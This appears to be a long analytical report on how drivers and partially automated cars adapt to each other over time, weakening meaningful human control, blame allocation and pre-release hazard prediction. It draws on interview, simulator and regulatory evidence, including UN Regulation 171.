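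## How mutual adaptation weakens human control

A student and a robot arm that settled into a poor way of passing an object failed to complete a handover, but a driver and a Level 2 car that settle into a poor way of driving can crash, and the driver is legally expected to answer for it. Adaptation can undo each of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for meaningful human control: a moral operational design domain, compatible representations, sufficient ability and authority, and an explicit link to a responsible human.

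### Use spreads beyond the intended domain

Nearly half of the Tesla drivers whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed had used Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Drivers can come to do this through ordinary learning. A driver tries the system on a country road, nothing goes wrong, and she tries it again. Suppose it makes a dangerous error there once in 200 trips, a rate invented for illustration. After 20 trips each, about 90 per cent of such drivers will have seen no error and will conclude from experience that the system works on that road. Any rare error has a similar effect.

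Software updates can shift the boundary in the same direction. If a manufacturer trains a new version on recordings from customers' cars, and many customers drive outside the intended domain, the software may improve on those roads. Drivers then find the unintended use more attractive, which produces more recordings. Nobody has decided that the system ought to operate there, although the point of a moral domain is to make somebody take that decision. This loop is a possibility and not a documented case.

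A car can also leave its moral domain while still on the motorway. Using a Level 2 system there is acceptable because the driver is assumed to be watching the road. Once the driver habitually looks away, that assumption no longer holds, even though the road still suits the software. Geofencing cannot detect that the driver has stopped paying attention.

### Each side's picture of the other goes out of date

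Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Calvert and colleagues list faulty sensors in a new automatic control system among the causes, along with poor design and testing. The pilots did not know the aircraft had this system and did not manage to intervene. Only the machine had changed, so this was not co-adaptation, but it shows that professional training for an earlier version may not be enough for a new one.

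Drivers get far less instruction than pilots. At the workshop behind *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, eleven invited experts from research, industry and government reported that some drivers do not know which mode their vehicle is in. Drivers can also be wrong about their vehicle because they did not notice an update.

The software's model of the driver can go out of date too. If it estimated her attentiveness during her cautious first weeks, the estimate reflects habits she has since dropped. The two errors reinforce each other when she believes the car needs less watching than it does and the software overestimates how closely she is watching.

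A display can correct part of this. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, reanalysed 99 of the 103 interviews that Nordhoff and colleagues had collected. Some drivers compared the vehicles shown on the car's screen with what they could see themselves, and one judged the screen to be about 95 per cent accurate. A driver can learn from this check what the car has detected, but not how the software will respond or whether the last update changed its response.

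### Authority stays while ability fades

In the same interviews, drivers described how ready they were to intervene, and Suryana and colleagues compared their answers with Tesla's instructions to stay alert, keep hands on the wheel, be ready to act and remain responsible. Thirty-nine drivers said they kept both hands on the wheel, and 13 said they kept one. Twenty-six said their alertness depended on which system they were using, and 28 said the same of their readiness to act. They were generally more relaxed with Autopilot, which they trusted more, than with FSD Beta.

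One driver had grown comfortable with the system and no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. Another was so used to the car keeping its lane that driving without this help felt like starting to drive all over again. Both still had authority over the car but, by their own accounts, had lost some of the ability to use that authority well.

Nineteen drivers still explicitly accepted that they had to maintain control and responsibility, and the opposite view was too rare to form its own category. Suryana and colleagues conclude that Tesla's systems did not fully satisfy the conditions for meaningful human control, partly because accepting responsibility did not keep drivers vigilant.

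The interviews are better evidence that readiness varies with trust than that it declines over the years, because each driver was interviewed only once and described earlier habits from memory. Some drivers may also have given the answers that sounded most responsible. Suryana and colleagues treated the driver as the accountable person because Tesla's guidelines do, so they tested whether drivers fill the role Tesla assigns them, but not whether that role is reasonable.

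Other evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. The workshop experts feared that drivers would lose skill as they drove less, but they offered no measurements. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, which covers January 2015 to August 2025, reports that distraction contributed to 28.7 per cent of crashes involving low-level automated vehicles and 9.8 per cent of crashes involving other vehicles. For fatigue, the figures were 18.5 and 12.1 per cent. However, journalists choose which crashes to report, and they may take more interest in a distracted driver when the car has automation.

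### When nobody could foresee what the machine would do

The remaining property is a link between the system's actions and a human who is aware of being responsible for them. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) explains why this link is hard to establish when machines learn. He argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

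For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has this control. It specifies how the machine will respond, so the operator can handle it predictably, and she accepts responsibility by switching it on. The manual may be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that.

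A machine that keeps learning in use stops behaving as its manual describes. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted its behaviour that day. Such errors are unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error. Nobody then has enough control to be fairly held responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept the gap.

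A car's manual could likewise describe the rule steering support uses to adapt to the car's owner, but not how the support will behave after a year of adapting to her. Mutual adaptation makes this behaviour harder to predict than the lift's, because even engineers who understood the learning rule perfectly would also have to know how she would respond to each change. Software that changes only through updates is easier for the manufacturer to predict, since it can test every version before release, but may be no easier for a driver who does not know what has changed.

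### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that "responsibility" covers several things, each of which can be missing independently of the others. The table lists their four gaps and applies each to a car that adapts.

| Gap | What is missing | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anybody who deserves blame for a harm | Driver and software drift into braking late, which neither she nor the engineers could have foreseen |
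| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their part in events to one another | A driver cannot say why her car followed so closely, or how her own habits contributed |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A regulator approves an update but cannot explain its effects, because the training method is a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | Engineers improve comfort and regard drivers' changing habits as somebody else's concern |

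Learning software is only one cause of these gaps. Large organisations have long produced them, because many people each contribute a little to an outcome and none of them controls it. Driving automation adds more contributors, since a car's behaviour may depend on its driver, its manufacturer, several software suppliers, other drivers whose trips supplied training data, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers.

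Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a culpability gap causes practical harm, because people who can expect to escape blame have less reason to prevent accidents, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. They also repeat the philosopher John Danaher's warning that the wish to blame somebody may lead people to find a scapegoat. In a Level 2 car, that could be the driver, who is always present.

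### Whom people blame

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame a driver less when she is less able to prevent a crash. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of a story. In every version, a car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then encountered an unknown situation and signalled the driver to take over immediately. She failed to, and the car crashed.

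In one version, the driver had been paying full attention. In the other four she was distracted, briefly or for longer, either because she had chosen to use the entertainment screen or because her mind had wandered. Participants used 100-point scales to rate how aware she was and how able to take control, and then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were for the crash. The table gives the main coefficients from the statistical model.

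| Comparison | Coefficient | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's awareness, distracted against attentive | −30.9 | −34.9 to −25.8 |
| Driver's responsibility, distracted against attentive | 10.2 | 0.3 to 21.5 |
| Responsibility, for each extra point of ability | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.23 |
| Responsibility, by cause of distraction | −4.4 | −10.3 to 1.9 |
| Responsibility, car against driver | −65.4 | −80.0 to −50.7 |
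| Responsibility, manufacturer against driver | −55.6 | −70.4 to −36.2 |

Distracted and attentive drivers differ by about 46 points in awareness and 15 points in responsibility. Each difference is one and a half times the coefficient because of how the researchers coded the groups.

The coefficient of 0.07 matters most for meaningful human control. If responsibility should not exceed ability, a driver who is much less able to act should bear much less responsibility. According to the model, however, participants would assign only 3.5 points less responsibility to a driver they considered 50 points less able, and the true difference could be zero. They recognised that distraction had reduced the driver's ability but still held her responsible, and they did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer when she was less able to act.

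Participants' written reasons help to explain their ratings. Many argued that the driver had chosen to use the car, that the manual told her to supervise it, and that she should have expected it to fail. These arguments are fair against a driver who decides to read the news, but weaker against one whose mind wanders, because long, uneventful supervision tends to cause mind wandering. Participants nevertheless blamed both about equally. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people may be unaware of how automation affects attention. They did not tell participants about these effects, so they do not know whether doing so would have changed the ratings.

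The stories were hypothetical, and 201 of the 250 participants had never or rarely driven a partially automated car. The comparison of long and short distraction may also be flawed, because the published text of the long-daydream story still describes the driver as inattentive for "a few seconds". This could partly explain why duration had no significant effect on blame.

Beckers and colleagues call their result a culpability gap, but they use the term slightly differently from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, for whom the gap exists when nobody deserves the blame. In Beckers and colleagues' result, people blame a driver who may not deserve it. Both can be true of the same crash, since the public may blame the driver even when nobody deserves the blame.

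### Feeling in control of a car that fails silently

If drivers could tell when they were losing control, they might correct the problem themselves, and manufacturers could detect it by asking them. George and colleagues examined how well drivers' feelings match their behaviour. Their 24 participants, 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual reality headset and drove 1.4 kilometres of winding rural road nine times: once manually, four times under haptic shared control and four times under traded control, with the automated trials in random order.

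The car held a steady 50 km/h and participants could only steer. They had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the oncoming lane. The researchers had warned them that the system might cause collisions and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely. In every automated trial, the system silently steered towards a motorcyclist.

After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. The researchers did not ask about the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in both modes. They also recorded how participants drove. The table shows the difference between the modes in standard deviations of each measure.

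| Measure | Traded compared with shared control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the silent failure | 1.33 longer | < 0.001 |
| Driver's maximum steering torque | 0.57 higher | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 shorter | 0.03 |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 fewer | < 0.001 |
| Conflict in steering torques | 0.10 lower | 0.42 |

Shared control did better than traded control on reaction time, effort and safety margin, as the researchers had predicted. The difference in takeovers is harder to interpret, because the two modes needed different definitions of a takeover. Under traded control, it meant that the driver pushed hard enough to disengage the automation. Under shared control, it meant that the driver and the automation began to push against each other, which can happen repeatedly during one manoeuvre. Participants also tended to rate shared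 control higher for having sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust, though the researchers had made no predictions about these ratings. Both modes got high ratings for responsibility, with no significant difference.

George and colleagues then tested 15 predictions about how the ratings would relate to driving behaviour, and only one held. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her (slope −0.34, p = 0.001).

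In another significant result, opposite to the prediction, people who reacted later to the silent failure reported more control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). Objectively, a faster reaction should mean better control. George and colleagues suggest that people who react early need only a small correction and hardly notice it, while those who react late must make a large one and feel its effect.

They also consider complacency, where people who feel in control relax and so react late. They think the comparison between modes contradicts this, because shared control had both higher ratings for control and faster reactions. But the statistical model already adjusted for mode, so the slope reflects differences within each mode, and complacency could still explain some of them.

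The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. With 15 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce 0.75 significant results on average. Dividing the threshold by 15 to allow for this gives about 0.3 per cent. The steering conflict result meets this stricter threshold, but the reaction time result does not.

Felt control would be a poor test of real control even without the reaction-time result. Participants felt more understood because the steering wheel did not resist them, although the controller had fixed settings, followed a recorded path and could not understand their intentions. The high responsibility ratings are not reassuring either. Participants apparently accepted responsibility because they knew they had to intervene, whether or not the system left them well placed to do so.

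A driver might therefore feel increasingly understood by a car that adapts to reduce steering conflict, while becoming slower to correct it. This experiment could not show such a trend because only the human could adapt and the trials took about 14 minutes of driving. George and colleagues are concerned about drivers adapting while the software also changes, and call for longer studies.

### Why recordings are not enough either

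If drivers' reports are unreliable, recordings of their behaviour can only partly replace them, according to Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, which includes both the Tesla interviews and the simulator experiment. Recordings can show whether a car responded to its driver in a particular event, which bears on the tracking condition, but they cannot establish tracing, because that depends on what a person understands about the system and her own role. For example, a driver who brakes in time may have understood the danger or merely been startled.

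Suryana's dissertation is also more cautious than the paper about the link between slow reactions and felt control. It presents the link as an exploratory finding, whereas the paper presents it as a test of a prediction, with a result opposite to the one predicted.

One of the propositions for debate in Suryana's dissertation is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. This fits some remarks from simulator participants, who said they felt more responsible in critical situations and when they distrusted the system, and less responsible on monotonous stretches. The "only" is too strong, since one participant felt responsible even when not actively controlling the car. But if the proposition is even partly right, each update that makes the automation more reliable also removes a reason for drivers to feel responsible.

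### Could designers and regulators hold the control instead?

The person who satisfies the tracing condition need not be the driver. A manufacturer with recordings from a million cars may know more about how drivers' habits change than any driver does. Regulators have power too, as when Tesla changed the software in two million cars in the Autopilot recall. According to the workshop paper, the ability of manufacturers, authorities and other road users to influence a vehicle is as important as the driver's. Perhaps drivers' loss of control matters less if these other people keep theirs.

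However, control from a distance is slow. When the simulated car steered towards the motorcyclist, only the driver could act in time. Level 2 systems depend on the driver to intervene at such moments. Designers can take over this role only by building a car that doesn't need the driver's help, which would no longer be a Level 2 car.

Designers also need foresight. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt the traditional assumption that designers have "exclusive control" when a system's behaviour depends on a chain of manufacturers, programmers and users. The objection still partly holds here, because engineers can foresee behaviour statistically. They cannot predict which owner will start reading at the wheel, but the month-long studies give them good reason to expect that some will. Matthias himself accepts that the maker of the lift could be responsible for selling it without proper warning of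 its dangers. Designers can therefore be held responsible for known patterns of adaptation, though it is hard to extend this to patterns that nobody has yet observed.

Some philosophers see little harm in the gap that remains. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if people took reasonable precautions and kept the risk as low as was feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that the dispute about AI is about what counts as reasonable care. Engineers have established standards for bridges, but they have no comparable standard for how much a driver's attention may decline in the first year of ownership.

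But if designers do hold the control, they should also carry the responsibility, and at present they often do not. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The car did not brake because Uber had disabled its emergency braking to reduce clashes with human interventions. Federal investigators nevertheless blamed the safety driver, among others, for inattention and failure to intervene. Her job was to supervise a test vehicle, so her case differs from an ordinary owner's, but Uber's decision had made her attention the last safeguard.

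The workshop experts likewise distinguished nominal liability, which a rule can assign to anybody, from real responsibility. The objection is therefore a good reason to hold manufacturers accountable for more crashes, but not to leave Level 2 drivers liable for what other people control. Clearer rules might also help manufacturers. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) argues that uncertainty about manufacturers' liability raises the price of automated cars and slows their adoption.

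### What if the driver adapts knowingly?

A driver who fixes a weight to the steering wheel knows what she is doing, and perhaps a driver who has learned how long she can ignore a reminder does too. Such drivers are arguably exercising control, because they have decided how much attention to give and have shaped the system to suit themselves. Many of Beckers's participants reasoned similarly when they said that the driver had made a voluntary choice.

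This objection is right about blame in the clearest cases, where responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as with drunk driving. But a drunk driver is to blame because he gave up control of the car. A driver who defeats the attention check likewise gives up control, since her earlier choice does not help her notice a motorcyclist. Meaningful human control requires both tracing and tracking, and in such a case tracing may succeed while tracking fails, because driver and car together no longer respond to the reasons for braking.

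Most adaptation is also less deliberate than fixing a weight to a wheel. The driver in the drift model might knowingly accept each small reduction in her share of the work without ever choosing the end result, in which she contributes nothing. To choose that result, a driver would have to know how the software will respond to her new habits, which is hard to learn when it personalises slowly.

She would also have to know how the automation is affecting her abilities. Beckers and colleagues use the term "unwitting omissions" for failures by people who do not realise that they have become less able to do what others expect of them. The simulator result for reaction time, if it holds up, would make this worse, because the drivers who reacted most slowly would have the least reason to suspect a problem.

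Adapting knowingly can still increase a driver's control when the driver learns something true about the system and acts on it. The Tesla owners who supervised FSD Beta more closely than Autopilot did this, although a software update could make what they had learned out of date.

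## Predicting unwanted behaviour before release

A driver who doesn't know how her car's software will respond to her habits can hardly predict what behaviour will emerge as the two adapt to each other. The manufacturer can predict this better because it can study the software and observe many drivers before the car goes on sale. Its engineers can reason through possible behaviours on paper, simulate them, or lend cars to people and record what they do.

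### Hazard analysis of an attention reminder

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find how a system could cause harm even if every part works as designed. They need only a description of the system, so they can start before it is built. They define the losses they want to prevent, map who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could lead to each one, as Thomas (2025) explains in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*.

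One example is the reminder that a Level 2 car shows when the driver seems inattentive. The loss to prevent is a death or injury. The hazard is that the car approaches something its automation cannot handle while the driver is not watching the road.

The engineers then draw the control loop. In Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024), a controller has a process model, which is its estimate of the state of whatever it controls, and a control algorithm, which chooses an action based on that estimate. Feedback updates the estimate. Here the controller is the attention software, which acts on the driver's attention by showing the reminder. Its feedback is torque on the steering wheel, and its process model has two values, "attentive" and "inattentive".

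The diagram can show the software controlling the driver, even though her job is to supervise the car, because the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) distinguishes control from obedience. It can therefore include a reminder that she is free to ignore. A second loop shows her controlling the car. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* criticises diagrams that place the human only at the top, because a driver may both supervise the automation and share the basic steering and braking with it.

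According to the handbook, a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type of error | Example for the reminder |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The software gives no reminder while the driver reads with a hand resting on the wheel |
| Provided | The software shows a reminder on the central screen while the driver is watching a hazard ahead |
| Wrong time | The software gives the reminder after the driver has already lost track of the traffic |
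| Wrong duration | The software ends the reminder while the driver, who has just nudged the wheel, is still reading |

According to the handbook, each entry should describe the true situation, not the controller's estimate of it. The software classing the driver as attentive is a cause, so it belongs in the next step. For the last row, the sensor detects the nudge, the process model changes to "attentive", and the algorithm ends the reminder. Thomas describes a similar chain of events in a spacecraft. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a touchdown signal in mid-air, so the computer shut off the thrusters and the craft crashed.

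### Asking what the driver will learn

This analysis shows that a nudge can silence the reminder, but not why drivers would nudge more often over the weeks. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) gives the human controller a process model too, with a separate step in which the person updates it. Engineers can build on that step by asking, for each system response, what the driver did just before it, what she gained, and what she will therefore do more often.

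| System's response | What the driver may learn | New situation to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| The reminder ends after a nudge | A nudge is enough | She nudges without looking up |
| Only later warnings carry a penalty | The first warning is free | She uses it as a timer |
| A request to look up ends after a glance | A glance is enough | She looks away for long spells, with brief glances between them |
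| The reminder appears while she is holding the wheel | It has little to do with her attention | She answers it automatically |

The engineers then look for unsafe control actions in each new situation. If the software also learns, they consider how it might adapt too. A driver who answers reminders promptly may look attentive in the data, so the software might start to remind her less often. The engineers repeat the analysis until a round produces nothing new.

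The original text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the UN rules for Level 2 systems, requires a car to ask a driver to look back once she has looked away for 5 seconds. She counts as visually engaged again once she has looked back for as long as the situation requires, with a minimum of 0.2 seconds. If a car used that minimum and restarted its timer after every glance, she could look away for 4.8 seconds in every 5 without ever being asked to look back. At 100 km/h, she would travel 133 metres between glances.

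The drafters evidently anticipated this, because the regulation also requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short look-aways, such as requiring a longer look back. It leaves the details to manufacturers, so engineers would also need to ask what drivers will learn from that strategy. The same issue arises in guidance from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, which gives hands returning to the wheel as one example of re-engagement that may end a warning. In a car that accepts this, a driver can end the warning by putting her hands back on the wheel while she continues reading.

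STPA is a worst-case method, so engineers include unsafe actions regardless of how likely they are or whether a safeguard exists. They can therefore identify a habit that no driver has yet formed, but they cannot tell what share of drivers will form it.

They can also overlook habits. The handbook calls its four types of error provably complete, but that claim does not cover the situations in which errors occur, and drivers create new situations. For example, few analysts would have listed a tungsten bar attached with Velcro. Thomas's 2025 method gives scenarios a formal structure so that reviewers can spot gaps. Even so, the table above was much easier to fill in after Mueller and colleagues had recorded Tesla drivers nudging the wheel.

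The results can guide later tests. *A system safety assurance framework human vehicle interactions* cites estimates that automated cars would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to demonstrate their safety. It argues that the kinds of situation matter more than the mileage, and uses STPA's model of the driver's understanding to choose which situations to test.

### Simulated drivers who change with experience

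A simulation can estimate how many drivers will form a habit, and how soon. It needs models of the car, its software, the traffic and the driver, and the driver model has to change with experience.

A fixed driver model always responds to the same situation in the same way. If engineers had fitted one to the first week of Mueller's study, it would have missed both the later rise in first reminders and the fall in escalated ones. An adaptive model includes a rule for what the driver carries over from one trip to the next. A very simple rule for how long she looks away at a time, after a trip on which nothing went wrong, might be:

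new glance length = old glance length × (1 + g)

Here g is the growth per trip, and another rule would shorten the glances after a scare.

The unwanted behaviour can appear in the simulation under one learning rule but not another, as it did with the simulated players in Chasnov's cursor game.

To validate an adaptive model, engineers can fit it to data from some drivers' early weeks and test how well it predicts other drivers' later weeks. They should check its predictions for individual drivers as well as for the average. Predicting what drivers will do after a software change is a harder test, because a rule that fits behaviour under one version may fail under the next. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf warn in *Considering human/machine interactions* that the driver models built into automated vehicles are likely to become outdated as people adapt. The models that engineers use for testing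 are likely to become outdated for the same reason.

Small errors also compound. Suppose glances start at 1 second and grow by 1.5 per cent per trip, but the model uses a rate of 1 per cent. After 10 trips, the real glances last 1.16 seconds and the simulated ones 1.10, a difference that ordinary variation would easily hide. After 100 trips, they last 4.4 and 2.7 seconds. A model can therefore pass a two-week validation and still predict behaviour in the sixth month badly.

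When the software adapts as well, a small error can change the kind of outcome and not just its size. In the drift model, the driver had a target of 0.90 and stopped contributing after 120 trips. Nobody can measure a driver's standards precisely enough to distinguish that target from 0.95, at which she would take about twice as long to stop, or from 1.0, at which she would never stop.

Engineers can run the simulation with many plausible values for uncertain quantities, such as how fast drivers learn, instead of one best guess for each. If the driver's share of control falls sharply under most of these values, the design is suspect. If it does so only when drivers learn unusually fast, the engineers know to measure learning speed in a trial.

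Regulation 171 lets manufacturers include virtual tests in an application for approval if they show that their tools are credible. No model of how drivers adapt over months of using partial automation appears to have passed the checks described above. Recent models cover shorter periods. For example, the 2025 car-following model of risk-averse and risk-taking drivers describes changes that can happen within a single trip.

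### Trials with people

A trial needs no driver model, but its setting and length limit what it can reveal. Short simulator sessions are good for finding quick compensation, such as the extra speed that drivers with haptic guidance chose within minutes, and for testing silent failures safely. But they miss habits that take weeks to form, and participants know they cannot get hurt.

A single session also measures each driver on only one day. In *Steering through Time*, Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026) had people wear a sensor wristband and answer several short surveys a day for a week before a simulator session in which they had to take over from the automation. Stable differences between people accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in reported stress and 15 per cent of the variation in sleep quality, so most of the variation was within the same person from one report to the next.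 Stable differences accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in a measure of heart rhythm during sleep.

This pilot study of 38 people helps to distinguish a driver's usual state from a bad day. It does not measure adaptation, because each person visited the simulator only once. All participants encountered an unexpected pedestrian first and a crash scene second, so the study cannot separate the effect of practice from that of event type. A study of adaptation would need repeated visits and a varied order of events.

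In role-played automation, a hidden operator does the work of software that does not exist yet. Engineers can use it to see how people respond to a new idea and to schedule errors that would otherwise be rare. The operator can also imitate software that learns, by following a written rule for changing the car's behaviour between sessions. But the operator may adapt to the participant in ways the software would not, and the trial would then show how two people adapt to each other instead of how a person and the software do.

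Field trials lasting several weeks, such as the Volvo and Tesla studies, include the boredom and errands of ordinary driving. But researchers cannot schedule rare errors on public roads, and a software update during the trial can make the results hard to interpret.

To detect co-adaptation, researchers could randomly assign drivers to three groups. The first group drives cars that learn from them, and the second drives cars with fixed software. The third drives cars that copy the changes in another driver's learning car, regardless of what their own drivers do. If a habit develops only in the first group, it depends on mutual adaptation. If it also develops in the third group, software that changes is enough to cause it.

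Manufacturers also use professional safety drivers to test new software on the road. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these drivers adapt too, and become less vigilant as the software improves. Engineers fix the faults that the drivers notice. Suppose a car has 100 faults that are easy to notice and 100 that are hard, and the drivers catch 90 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones. After the repairs, 10 easy faults and 80 hard ones remain, so the share of hard ones has risen from 50 to 89 per cent. Customers then have to supervise a car whose remaining faults are mostly ones that professionals missed.

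### How long and how many drivers?

For a slow drift that affects most drivers, running the trial for longer helps more than adding people. A standard approximation gives the number of drivers needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average change at the usual 5 per cent threshold:

drivers needed = (2.8 × spread / average change)²

Suppose that distraction rises by an average of 1 percentage point a month, and that the standard deviation of the change across drivers is 5 points. A one-month trial would need 196 drivers. After three months the average change would be 3 points, and about 22 drivers would be enough. The estimate of 22 is somewhat optimistic, because drivers change at different rates and the standard deviation would therefore grow over time.

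A rare habit requires many drivers. If one driver in 50 develops it during the trial, the probability that a trial with n drivers includes no case is:

probability of no case = 0.98ⁿ

If one in 50 drivers eventually develops a habit, about three out of four trials with 14 drivers, as in the Tesla study, would miss it completely. If the habit forms slowly and only a third of those drivers develop it during the trial, only one in 150 drivers would show it.

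| Drivers in the trial | No case, if 1 in 50 develop the habit during it | No case, if 1 in 150 do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 75% | 91% |
| 29 | 56% | 82% |
| 150 | 5% | 37% |

Even when unwanted behaviour occurs, researchers may not recognise it. One driver who suddenly starts to read at the wheel barely changes the average of a large group, so researchers need to follow each driver separately and measure often. If the software learns, they should also record its internal values, since these can change gradually before the car's behaviour suddenly switches.

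How often the triggering event occurs matters too. Suppose the automation makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles. Between them, the Tesla drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot, so there would be a 30 per cent chance that none of them met such an error. The average participant, who drove about 870 of those miles, would have a 92 per cent chance of finishing the month without one. A trial of that size could show how drivers behave when nothing goes wrong, but not how they respond to the error or what they learn from it.

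### Foreseeable misuse and the UN rules

ISO 21448 is an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, and from misuse that engineers could reasonably have foreseen. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht et al., 2025) illustrates the standard's model of a hazardous event with a car that is poor at detecting lanes. The car drives over a snow-covered kerb, and someone is standing at the bus stop beyond it. The harm requires the weakness in the design, the the snow that triggers it and the person's presence.

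The same model fits the attention reminder. The design weakness is that the sensor measures torque instead of attention, the trigger is a driver who nudges the wheel while reading, and the additional condition is a stationary vehicle ahead. But drivers nudge the wheel while reading more often as they adapt to the reminder, so an engineer who estimates the trigger's frequency from new users will underestimate the risk.

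What counts as foreseeable also changes as evidence accumulates. After Mueller's study, a manufacturer could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen drivers nudging the wheel to silence a reminder. *FAT Schriftenreihe 369*, from the German carmakers' association VDA, already lists foreseeable misuse and confusion about the driver's role as concerns about Level 2 systems that allow hands-free driving.

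Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to take effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse. Its introduction predicts that the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it and to supervise it less over time. It also notes that driver monitoring cannot directly detect a wandering mind.

The rules have changed quickly. The original version took effect on 22 September 2024, according to its official text, though CLEPA gives a slightly later date. A first series of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 under a United Nations notice (2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), it added manoeuvres that the car initiates and let some systems skip requests to hold the wheel. The series that a UN committee adopted in June 2026 extends both changes. Milwaukee Sun's *Mercedes gets approval for assisted driving on city streets* gives January 2027 as the expected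 start date for what is probably this series.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) includes minutes of the January meeting, where China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough and asked whether anyone had evaluated them before amending them. The head of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not a response to safety deficiencies. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data, which suggests that it had little. Norway's representative welcomed the improved driver monitoring but feared that the wider permissions would bring these systems too close to full automation.

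### Approving updates

Regulation 171 also covers changes after approval. Manufacturers must identify the software version in each car and comply with UN Regulation 156, which governs how they manage software updates. They must notify the approval authority of every change to the vehicle type. The authority can accept the change as harmless, request more tests or require a new approval.

These provisions concern whether the modified system still meets the requirements. They do not mention habits owners formed with the old version, which may not suit the new one. The checks could miss the effects of personalisation altogether, because two cars with the same software version could behave differently after a year of learning from different owners.

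Experts at the workshop behind *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* proposed assessing drivers repeatedly too, and adjusting the assessment when an update changes the system. This would test the driver and the new software together, but Regulation 171 doesn't require it because its requirements apply to manufacturers, not drivers.

### Has anyone predicted an adaptation correctly?

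Human trials have the best record of anticipating what drivers later did on the road, but that record is thin. In Rudin-Brown and Parker's 2004 test-track study, drivers did more of a secondary task when they had adaptive cruise control. In 2026, Klauer and colleagues reported a similar pattern in road recordings of drivers using Level 2 systems. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, an early on-road study of a Tesla Model S, found complacency and confusion about which mode was active, years before the Autopilot recall addressed both.

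These studies anticipated the direction of change, but not how many drivers would change or how fast. The Tesla was also already on sale. The UK government's evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, found that trust generally grows with familiarity, so a vague prediction that drivers will come to rely on automation is easy to get right. Even so, in a study by Russell and others, 120 drivers looked away from the road equally often with the automation on or off.

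In published work, no hazard analysis or adaptive simulation appears to have predicted a specific habit that researchers later found among drivers. Manufacturers keep most of their analyses private, so there may be unpublished successes.

The Gripen fighter is a clearer example from aviation. Its makers had foreseen the kind of oscillation that caused the 1993 crash, but they underestimated how likely it was. Such oscillations develop in seconds, so engineers can reproduce them many times in a simulator, which they cannot do with a year of someone's driving.

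### Why prediction is not enough

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the consequences of adaptation are hard to anticipate and will develop gradually, so somebody has to monitor both the vehicles and the people as they change. A critic could answer that weakly emergent behaviour is predictable in principle, and that calling it unpredictable excuses poor testing. Many unwanted habits, including nudging the wheel, are indeed simple enough to find before release.

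Some of the information needed for a full prediction does not exist before release. A manufacturer may train next year's software on recordings of this year's drivers. Before this year's release, neither the recordings nor next year's software exists, so nobody can simulate how people will respond to that software, even with better driver models.

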